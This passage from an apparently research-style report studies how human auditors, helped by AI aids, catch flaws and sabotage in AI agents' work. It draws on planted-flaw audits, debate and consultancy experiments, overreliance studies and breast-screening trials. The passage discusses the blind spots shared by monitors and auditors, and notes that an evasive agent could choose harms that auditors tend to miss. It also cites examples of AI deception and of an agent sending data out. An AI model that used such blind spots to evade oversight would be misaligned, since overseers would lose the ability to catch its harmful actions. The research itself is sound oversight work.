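| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.1% | 55.9% | 29.7% |

A person with two Opus audits, other AI tools and 90 minutes did about as well as one Opus audit alone. The strongest models did better than people and also seemed better at separating corrupted records from honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Fable 5.1 and 0.74 for Astra. Weaker models were worse than people at finding flaws, with Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scoring 11.8% on major flaws.

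With only ten projects, none of these leads is certain. Across all 33 flaws, Fable 5.1 scored 15.2 percentage points higher than people (95% interval −2.3 to 31.8), and its AUROC was 0.14 higher (interval −0.04 to 0.33). The intervals for Astra and Sol also include zero.

People and models worked under different conditions. People could run experiments, read the supplied audits and learn the correct answer after each audit, while the models could do none of these. But people could not use Fable 5.1 or Astra, because neither had been released by the cut-off date. Auditors with those models might have scored higher.

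The researchers had also used four of the ten projects to develop the models' instructions, which could have given the models an unfair advantage. But the gap was wider on the other six projects, where Fable 5.1 scored 54.2% on major flaws and people scored 24.2%. People's AUROC on those six fell to 0.51.

Models fully identified six flaws that no person fully identified. Sol found two that people had missed entirely, and Astra and Fable 5.1 both found another. People fully identified only one flaw that every model missed. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any person or model, and five of those were major flaws that no audit identified even in part.

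The studies of ordinary code and research papers described earlier gave more reason to hope that people would notice what models miss. In this study, people added little. One person's audit pooled with one by Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on major flaws, compared with 55.9% for two audits by Fable 5.1. But the people had read the Opus audits and nearly all had worked with other models, so they may have missed the same flaws as the models more often than people working alone would have.

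### How far auditors followed the supplied audits

Several results give some evidence of how much auditors used the two audits they each received, though the study did not compare each auditor's guesses with those in the audits.

Together, the two supplied audits earned 38.2% of the available credit on major flaws, while the people who had them earned 25.2%. Someone who copied only the right answers from the two audits would have beaten the average auditor, but no real auditor could have known which answers were right. The audits contained ten proposed fixes, most of them probably wrong, and auditors could submit only five guesses. Across all nine models, only 18% of the fixes proposed for corrupted records matched a planted flaw.

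In at least one clear case, auditors ignored or rejected a correct answer from the model, which is the opposite of overreliance. The model's audits, which were supplied to them, fully identified a flaw that no person identified even partially.

In the 93 audits done under the final version of the procedure, auditors wrote down which tools had been useful. They listed AI agents in 87 and the supplied audits in only 21. More accurate auditors listed the supplied audits about as often (11 of 47 audits) as less accurate ones (10 of 46). But an auditor might have taken an idea from a supplied audit without listing it as a useful tool.

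Results from one record, which contained three major and three minor flaws, suggest that the supplied audits could influence auditors. After 30 minutes, all five auditors had fully identified the same major flaw, a badly chosen training setting, though one described it more vaguely at the end. Nobody identified either of the other two major flaws, and only one auditor partially identified a minor one.

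According to Shenoy and colleagues, a test in the record exposed the training setting, which is how first the AI audits and then the auditors found it. Reviewers in the university code review experiment also tended to comment on the same lines when they started from the same critique. Here, though, the auditors might have all found the training setting without any aid, because the evidence was easy to see. One of the other two major flaws was probably too hard for anyone to find, since no model found it, but both Astra and Fable 5.1 found the other. Auditors may have stopped looking once they had a convincing explanation, but the study can't show whether they would have caught the flaw those two models found if the supplied audits had not pointed them elsewhere.

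### Three short audits or one long one

Because auditors wrote reports after 30 minutes, Shenoy and colleagues could compare one long audit with several short ones that took the same total time. On major flaws, one 90-minute audit scored 25.2%, while the pooled first 30 minutes of three people's audits of the same record scored 39.0%. With 60 minutes in total, two people working 30 minutes each scored 31.6%, and one person working for an hour scored 18.4%. Pooling also did better on minor flaws, where three 30-minute audits scored 35.3% and one 90-minute audit scored 18.4%.

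Different people notice different flaws, and individual auditors made little progress after the first half hour, so dividing the time among several people seems sensible. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone a 30-minute audit. They made the comparison afterwards from unfinished 90-minute audits. An auditor with only half an hour might skip the background reading and go straight to the most likely problems, or might rush and do worse.

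The pooled score also assumes that someone can pick out the correct guesses. The researchers knew the correct answers and kept the best guess for each flaw. A company would receive 15 guesses from three auditors and have to work out which were right, and the auditors' confidence would be little help. Part of the gain comes from having 15 guesses instead of five. A fairer test would let the auditor with 90 minutes submit 15 as well.

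Short audits take more time than they appear to, because the timed period excluded report writing and auditors could spend up to 45 minutes on each report. Three short audits could therefore take up to 225 minutes of people's time, compared with 135 for one long audit with a single report.

If there is a backlog, a company could also split the 90 minutes equally among three records. The score on major flaws was 20.9% after 30 minutes, not far below the 25.2% after 90. By the earlier budget formula, the short audits would find about two and a half times as many major flaws per hour of active work. If each report also took 45 minutes to write, that ratio would fall to about one and a half. However, the AUROC after 30 minutes was only 0.51, so the company would correctly guess more flaws but would identify which records were corrupted barely better than chance.

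### No auditor worked unaided

The most serious limitation of the study is that every auditor had AI help, whereas the experiments on code review and agent traces included people who worked without the aid under test. Unaided auditors might have scored 10% on major flaws, which would mean the aids helped a lot, or 40%, which would mean they did harm. The comparison with models alone suggests that a person added little to an Opus audit, but it does not show whether the Opus audits improved the person's performance.

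People also miss most planted errors when they work in more familiar ways, so the low scores are not evidence that the aids did harm either. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers gave peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers found about three on average. That is close to the auditors' score, but the two are not directly comparable because the *BMJ* reviewers read finished papers and did not have to search through code and logs.

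*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code behind them. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to ChatGPT. The unaided teams reproduced 94% of the results, the assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The unaided teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), reports that assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams.

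If AI assistance made auditors of corrupted research do worse, as it did in the trial, an unaided group would have scored above 25.2%. But the trial used a general-purpose chatbot from 2025 or earlier, which did far worse than people when it led the work. Opus 4.8 was about as good as the aided auditors at finding the planted flaws, and Fable 5.1 was probably better. An aid can help more when it is better at the task than its user, as OpenAI's experiment with CriticGPT showed. The errors in the trial also came from published research, where they were presumably accidental, and nobody had tried to make them hard to find.

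## Experiments on questioning a model and on reducing overreliance

The study of corrupted research could not show whether questioning a model helped its auditors. Other researchers have tested questioning more directly, in two simpler arrangements. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a person called the judge questions it and then decides. The experimenters choose the model's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge can question either. Supporters of debate expect a false claim to be harder to defend when an opponent tries to expose it.

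### Consultancy and debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and needed less information to decide. The researchers also compared AI debaters with more skilled human ones. With the humans, judges did better in debate and worse in consultancy, presumably because a persuasive speaker misleads judges more when nobody argues the other side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a related finding.

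These early results depended on the debaters knowing more than the judges. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that debate helped judges little once they had the same information as the debaters, and that extra rounds added nothing. Auditors still have a knowledge gap in practice, even though they can open the whole trace, because an auditor with 20 minutes to review a 600-line diff will have read far less of it than the model has.

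Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both arrangements on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges first recorded an answer and their confidence in it. They then went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, and answered again. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each arrangement.

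| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

(The paper splits the consultancy results further, by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. The table combines them.)

Averaged over right and wrong consultants, judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched about half the time. Judges with low initial confidence were especially easy to mislead. Of those who started with the right answer, 41% abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate.

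Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%. With debate, it was 0.231. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, but for sceptical judges it was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

### Questioning one trusted model

A trusted model should be right more often than a consultant, because a consultant is told to defend an answer chosen at random. Suppose auditors respond to the model as Rahman and colleagues' judges responded to consultants. If the model is right 90% of the time, the auditors will be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%), which is better than with debate. The model would need to be right only about 70% of the time to match debate, and about 52% to be better than no conversation at all.

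In the blind spot, where the model is wrong every time, the auditor's accuracy would fall from 61% to 37%, which those averages don't show. The earlier worked example had the same kind of drop, from 60% to 10%. This one is smaller, but it is based on data from real people.

Auditors may do better or worse with a sincere model than judges did with a consultant. A sincere model could concede a point when the auditor presses it, which a consultant has instructions not to do. But pressing a model does not always help, as Crupi and colleagues found when they asked ChatGPT directly about problems it had missed. Auditors who know that developers trust the model may also believe it more readily than the judges believed GPT-4o.

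An advantage of debate over questioning is that the auditor doesn't have to think of the right question. In the backup example, a model instructed to argue that the edit is harmful would look for the worst line in the script and might well find the permission change. However, both of Rahman and colleagues' debaters were GPT-4o, and two copies of the same model may miss the same fact. If neither notices that every account can now read the archive, they will argue about log retention instead, and the auditor won't learn of the permission change from the debate.

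Debate could also produce false alarms. If 5% of flagged actions are harmful, the model arguing for harm is defending a false claim 95% of the time. Rahman and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for true and false claims, so their results don't show how often the model would win those debates.

Debate also takes time. The sessions took about 11 minutes each, for a single sentence. Debate raised accuracy by a factor of 1.11, and if an auditor's sensitivity rose by the same factor, a 30-minute audit could grow by only about 3 minutes before the auditor caught less per week. A team with a backlog would therefore have to save debate for a few cases. Choosing the cases where the auditor feels unsure would probably leave out many errors, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study felt sure about most of the defects they missed.

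### Which help led fact-checkers astray

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of a model's output cause overreliance. Participants judged whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate. The aid was a model that split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of repeated attempts that reached the same verdict.

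The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and individual participants were right on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people were right more often. Jain and colleagues tested the aid on those 280 sentences because that is where a company would have most use for a person. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, got either no help or some part of the model's output.

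| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts made people even more accurate when the model was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people significantly, even without the reasoning. A verdict alone did not mislead them significantly, but the estimates were in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Participants had read several warnings that the model could mislead them,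 so a warning label is not enough.

This aid helped people on the 280 sentences although its verdicts were worse than those of unaided people, because its quotes were useful even when its conclusion was wrong. Fok and Weld would predict this, since a person can check a quote. The result differs from the code review experiments, which suggested that an aid raises a reviewer's performance only when it is better than the reviewer.

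One group saw a simple form of debate, in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. The group's accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants could not question either side, and they had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

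Every form of help made people slower, and the quotes slowed them more than most. They raised accuracy by a factor of only 1.09. If sensitivity rose by a similarly small factor, even this aid would probably fail the break-even test when there is a backlog.

The benefit also faded in a later round, when the participants had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the same low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The search results and quotes no longer made a detectable difference, and the complete output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Professional auditors would presumably be more like the practised group.

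### Earlier experiments on overreliance

The DeepMind results agree with most earlier research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more likely to succeed when people were better than the AI at the task, or when the AI did only part of the task.

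The test in the meta-analysis is harder than the one an audit team usually faces. A team with a backlog wants to know whether aided auditors beat unaided ones. Whether they also beat the model matters when a company is deciding whether to employ auditors at all. In the DeepMind study, aided people never beat the model on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Jain and colleagues did beat it by using the model's answers where its confidence was high and giving the remaining sentences to people. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw the quotes. However, they chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences, and some of the people who saw the quotes had practised in earlier rounds.

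Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this effect but also made people reject more good advice. In the same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance is often sensible, because people accept an answer when checking it takes more effort than they expect to gain. If so, explanations that make checking easy can reduce overreliance, and so can paying people more to be right. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of pay by offering participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unaided participants' accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong rose from 61%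 to 67%, so the bonus apparently made them try harder. But it did not reduce overreliance among people who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts. Rewarding audit staff for accuracy may therefore not protect them from a misleading explanation.

### Aids on safety tasks

Two studies from 2026 used tasks closer to auditing an agent than fact-checking a sentence is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included three sets of deception problems. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%. The gain was 17 percentage points when the model was right and 5 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

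Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This did not improve deception detection, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, rather than whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An aid that breaks an agent's work into steps could fail in the same way if its questions cover only whether each step was done properly, and not whether the agent had any reason to do it.

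Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including some about records of agents' work and plans for a household robot. They tested two AI aids. One, from Claude Sonnet, offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other, from Gemini, offered smaller questions, many of which it had already answered. The researchers took the most common answer from three people on each question.

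| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without → with the aid | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right, in percentage points | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| Overall accuracy, without → with the aid | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

A company that tracked only the last row would hardly notice that its people no longer corrected two fifths of the model errors they used to catch. People also became worse at judging unsafe robot plans, with accuracy falling from 90% to 81% with one aid and to 85% with the other. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so the aids apparently made them more inclined to call a plan safe.

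For example, an assistant answered a user's question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided people called this deceptive. The aid gave an argument for each answer. The argument for "not deceptive" was worded confidently, while the argument for "deceptive" was worded grudgingly but pointed out the earlier assumption. Two of the three people who saw both arguments wrongly chose "not deceptive".

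Shi and colleagues could not show that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of these differences may reflect who took part. The aids looked more helpful on agents' work. On 106 transcripts in which an agent might have been pursuing a hidden task, accuracy was about 61% without help, 66% with Sonnet's aid and 72% with Gemini's. With the aids, people were about as accurate as the models alone. But some of the answer key was doubtful. For example, it listed one transcript as innocent although the agent had sent data out.

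### Judge first, then read the aid

Buçinca and colleagues' result supports having auditors record a judgement before they see the aid. Shi and colleagues list this practice among the ideas that still need testing on safety tasks. All of Rahman and colleagues' judges answered before the conversation, and a wrong consultant still talked half of them out of a correct answer. The study had no group that skipped the first answer, so we can't tell whether judges would have done even worse without it.

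Judging an action before reading the aid takes much longer if the first judgement requires a full audit. In the earlier example, an unaided audit takes 30 minutes. If reading the aid adds 10, the auditor completes 60 audits a week and comes across three harmful actions, fewer than the 3.54 that an auditor who starts from the aid would catch. When there is a backlog, an auditor who does a full audit before reading the aid cannot catch more harmful actions in total than one who starts from the aid.

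A five-minute look at the diff would take less time than a full first judgement. Together with the 20-minute aided audit, it would allow 96 audits a week, covering 4.8 harmful actions. To match 3.54 catches, the quick look would have to raise sensitivity in the blind spot from 10% to about 59%, almost what a full unaided audit achieves. That seems unlikely for most changes, though it might work on a script as short as the backup one. A full first judgement is practical only when the queue is short.

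### Show evidence and hold back the verdict

This safeguard has the best direct support, from the DeepMind experiment. But the participants were paid online workers who checked single sentences, and the benefit disappeared once they had practice. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguard on people auditing agents. It also slows people down, because they read the evidence.

For the backup script, such an aid would quote the three pairs of changed lines, the steps at which the agent made each edit, and the manual's explanation of what "644" means. It would leave out the remark that the log change was probably an attempt to save space. Ordinary software can confirm that each quoted line appears in the trace, and DeepMind's system checked its quotes in a similar way. This check stops a model from inventing evidence and takes the auditor almost no effort.

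Evidence that the model never selects is a harder problem. Jain and colleagues counted the aid as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, but they note that its quotes may still have been sound. In the backup example, an aid that overlooked the permission change would show no quote about it. The DeepMind result may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens when the aid misses evidence, and an auditor should still see the whole list of changed files.

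### Use an unrelated second model

None of these experiments gave people help from two unrelated models. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a second model would add something, though less than people would. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's correct answers was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between either model and a group of three unaided people. Someone who always knew which source to believe could reach 75% accuracy with the two models, and 78% or 79% with one model and the people. On all eight datasets, people correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

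Two full explanations would take longer to read, and the DeepMind participants who saw two did no better than those who saw none. A company could instead show the auditor only the lines that the second model marks and the first does not. Suppose this adds three minutes to the 20-minute audit, the second model marks half of the harm in the first one's blind spot, and the auditor catches 80% of that half. Total catches then stay at about 3.6 a week, while catches in the blind spot rise from 0.18 to 0.70, nearly the unaided figure. These inputs are invented and leave out the second model's false alarms, which could easily take more than three minutes to check.

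### Insert cases with known answers

A company can plant known harmful actions in the queue and count how many the auditors catch. Researchers in all of these experiments used questions with known answers to measure people's performance. None of them tested whether planted cases also make auditors more alert.

Using six planted cases a week as a measurement would take only two of the 40 hours in the worked example and reduce real catches by only about 0.18. The cases should include some that the aid gets wrong, because the damage in Shi and colleagues' study didn't show in the overall figures. A company can find such cases by trying candidates on a model first, as OpenAI's contractors did. An auditor with 10% sensitivity on these cases will catch about 2 out of 20, compared with about 12 for an auditor with 60% sensitivity. At six cases a week, the company would see the difference in under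 a month.

Planted cases can only reveal blind spots that somebody has thought to test. They also have to look real, because if auditors learn to recognise them, the company will measure how well they spot tests instead of how well they audit.

### Audit a random share without the aid

We know that the model's reasoning misled people in the DeepMind study only because the study included unaided groups. An audit team can make a similar comparison by withholding the aid from a random share of cases. No experiment has tested this as a routine safeguard, but its effect on catches is easy to estimate. If the auditor in the worked example spends a tenth of the week on unaided audits, they complete 8 unaided audits and 108 aided ones. Total catches fall from 3.54 to 3.43, while catches in the blind spot rise from 0.18 to 0.23.

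The share has to be random because a model's confidence is a poor guide to where it needs correcting. In Xu and colleagues' deception problems, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of choosing when to prefer the human answer. On the robot plans and the deception tasks, including the agent transcripts, three of those methods all missed the same 59% or so of the errors that people could have corrected. In many of these, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

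At a 5% base rate, eight unaided audits a week would include only about 20 harmful actions a year, so comparing how many real cases auditors catch with and without assistance would take far too long. Planting known cases in both the aided and the unaided audits would give an answer within months. The company would then have to keep repeating the comparison, because the effect of the assistance can change. When the DeepMind participants were new to the task, seeing the complete output, with verdicts and confidence, did not lower their overall accuracy. A team that tested it only at that stage would have kept using it after it began to do harm.

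## Evidence from breast screening, security operations and AI laboratories

Some people already review queues sorted by software for a living. In breast cancer screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has cancer. Screening programmes handle far more cases than any experiment on auditors has, and they eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed.

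### How the Swedish trial used software

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found.

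In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in European programmes. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

Transpara also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. These marks stayed hidden until readers turned them on, which they were instructed to do only after reading the images themselves. Readers could see the risk score from the start, however, and Hernström and colleagues wanted a low score to make them less inclined to recall a woman and a high score to make them more inclined. In signal detection terms, the score moves the reader's threshold for recall up or down case by case. If the score is informative, this can catch more cancers without adding false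 alarms.

Sixteen radiologists did the reading, and most of them read over 5,000 examinations a year. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked with and without the software.

Transpara was thus both the monitor and the aid, so both would miss the same cancers. If it gave a mammogram with cancer a score of 3, only one reader checked the mammogram, and that reader saw a reassuring score and no marks.

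### More cancers from fewer readings

| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

(The numbers of interval cancers, which surfaced between screenings, follow from the published rates.)

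In the software group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without the software. False alarms hardly changed.

The readers' alarms were useful even though few of the women screened had cancer. About 30% of the women recalled in the software group had the disease. At a base rate of 1%, the auditors' flags in the sabotage study would have been useless, with only about one in 64 correct. The difference is mostly because the readers wrongly recalled only 1.5% of women in the trial, while the auditors wrongly flagged 35% of honest records.

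Readers also often overruled the software. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was obviously a false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women. CriticGPT's users similarly filtered out false claims.

Almost all of the saving came from dropping the second reader for about 92% of the women, so an audit team that already gives each flagged action to one person would miss most of this saving. AI-STREAM, a Korean study, is a closer match because one radiologist read each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.01 without, an increase of 14%. By the break-even test, they could take up to 14% longer on each mammogram with the software before they found fewer cancers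 per hour than without it.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists did not see the software's result, but a high risk score could send a case to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. One radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase in MASAI was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may have come partly from showing radiologists the software's findings, but the two studies also used different software. The review pools MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

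The MASAI results cannot show how much the score, the marks and the choice of who got a second reader each contributed. The gain also grew over time, from 20% more cancers found in the software group among the first 80,000 women to 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the software better or come to trust it more. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, by contrast, the benefit of the aid faded with practice.

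### Cancers that surface between screenings

If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the woman gets the same normal result as a healthy woman, so a count of cancers found at screening cannot reveal the shared mistake. Some of these cancers later cause symptoms, and doctors diagnose them before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues used these interval cancers as the trial's main outcome, counting those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

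There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which is 12% fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that the software reduced interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly met that standard.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of misses, because some of these cancers were invisible or did not exist at the time of screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the previous mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them by whether the cancer had been visible. The count also leaves out some misses, since a slow-growing cancer that both the software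 and the reader missed may cause no symptoms for years.

Slow-growing cancers may also make screening without the software look better than it was. The published sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. That total was 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of cancers. Some of the gap may be chance, but the rest is probably cancers in the control group that nobody had yet diagnosed, including some that would never have caused harm. If the control group really had about 419 cancers, its two readers found 63% of them, not the published 74%.

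The total can also hide a blind spot. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software's low scores led readers to miss ten cancers they would otherwise have found, while its marks led them to find 21 others that would have surfaced later. Interval cancers would still fall from 93 to 82, as in the published result. A small improvement across all kinds of cancer could produce the same total.

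Radiologists found more of most types of cancer with the software, but fewer invasive lobular cancers: 31, compared with 40 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues cite a smaller Spanish study that also found fewer lobular cancers with software, but also another study that found no sign that software gives these cancers lower scores. A programme that looked only at its total of 338 cancers would have had no reason to investigate the lobular cancers.

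A more direct test would be to run the software on the control group's mammograms after the trial. Researchers could then compare how many of the low-scoring cancers readers found in each group. If aided readers found fewer, the low scores or the loss of the second reader would be the likely cause. An audit team could do the same with the cases it audits without an aid, by generating the explanations afterwards without showing them to the auditor.

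### What people and software both miss

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives a rough measure of how often people and software miss the same cancers. It compared two versions of a commercial program, and the older one had the same version number as the program used in MASAI.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening that got the top score | 87.1% | 93.5% |
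| Interval cancers that got the top score | 45.0% | 44.5% |

Both versions were much less likely to give the top score to a cancer that people had missed than to one they had found, so the software's misses overlap with people's. But MASAI's version gave the top score to only about a tenth of all examinations, so 45% is high by comparison. The software must have detected something in many of the images that people had passed as normal. These figures don't show whether a radiologist would have believed it.

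The newer version did better on cancers that people had already found but no better on the ones they had missed. Similarly, if a company tests an upgraded auditing aid on harmful actions that its auditors caught in the past, the new model may look clearly better but be no more useful on the actions they overlooked.

### Readers who get a wrong suggestion

MASAI measured the overall effect of software that was usually right, but other experiments have measured what happens when such software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and told the radiologists that it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists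 reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged over 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). These radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still followed or were confused by them more than half the time.

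Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone on the same 12 mammograms. Matching the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and some wrong categories might have led to the same decision. The size of the drop is therefore a poor estimate of how many cancers radiologists would miss because of wrong suggestions.

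A pilot experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham provides that missing comparison. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that ten readers judged 60 cases without software and again six weeks later with a commercial program. The program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the program and 39% with it.

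Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cancers when readers had the program (0.44 per second, down from 0.47), and the fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). Readers apparently kept looking at the images but noticed less in them, or dismissed more of what they noticed.

Marks on harmless areas did less damage than missing marks did. On the 14 normal cases where the program raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 21% without it and 39% with it. One normal mammogram had three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the program. The low scores may have reassured them.

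This is close to the direct test that the worked example needed. The example assumed that sensitivity in the blind spot would fall from 60% to 10%. If it fell in the same proportion as in Nottingham, it would be about 33%. The aided auditor would then catch 0.59 harmful actions a week in the blind spot, compared with 0.72 without the aid. The aided auditor's total would be 3.95 a week, instead of the 3.54 in the example.

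That result still depends on the aid cutting the time per audit from 30 minutes to 20. In Nottingham, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the program made no marks and 34 seconds when it made four or more, which is 36% longer. If an aid lengthened audits by the same proportion, the auditor would make about 1.9 catches a week, fewer than the 2.4 made without it. In MASAI, so many women needed only one reader that total reading time would have fallen by about 24% even if every reading with the software had taken 36% longer.

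### How the trial and the experiments fit together

The Nottingham team chose many cases that the program got wrong. The program missed 35% of the cancers in the test, so a fall of 32 percentage points in readers' sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about 11 points. Readers would have to improve by about 17 points on the other cancers to offset this. If the program missed only 10% of cancers, an improvement of less than 4 points would be enough. MASAI's good overall result could therefore have occurred even if readers do much worse on cancers the software misses.

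Conditions in breast screening probably suit an aid better than conditions in auditing do. A radiologist can look over a whole mammogram in half a minute, with or without the software's marks. An auditor with an hour cannot read the whole record of a research project, so an aid has much more influence over what they read. Tumours also do not adapt to the software, whereas an agent trying to escape detection could choose the kinds of harm that its auditors tend to miss.

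### Security alerts and approval requests

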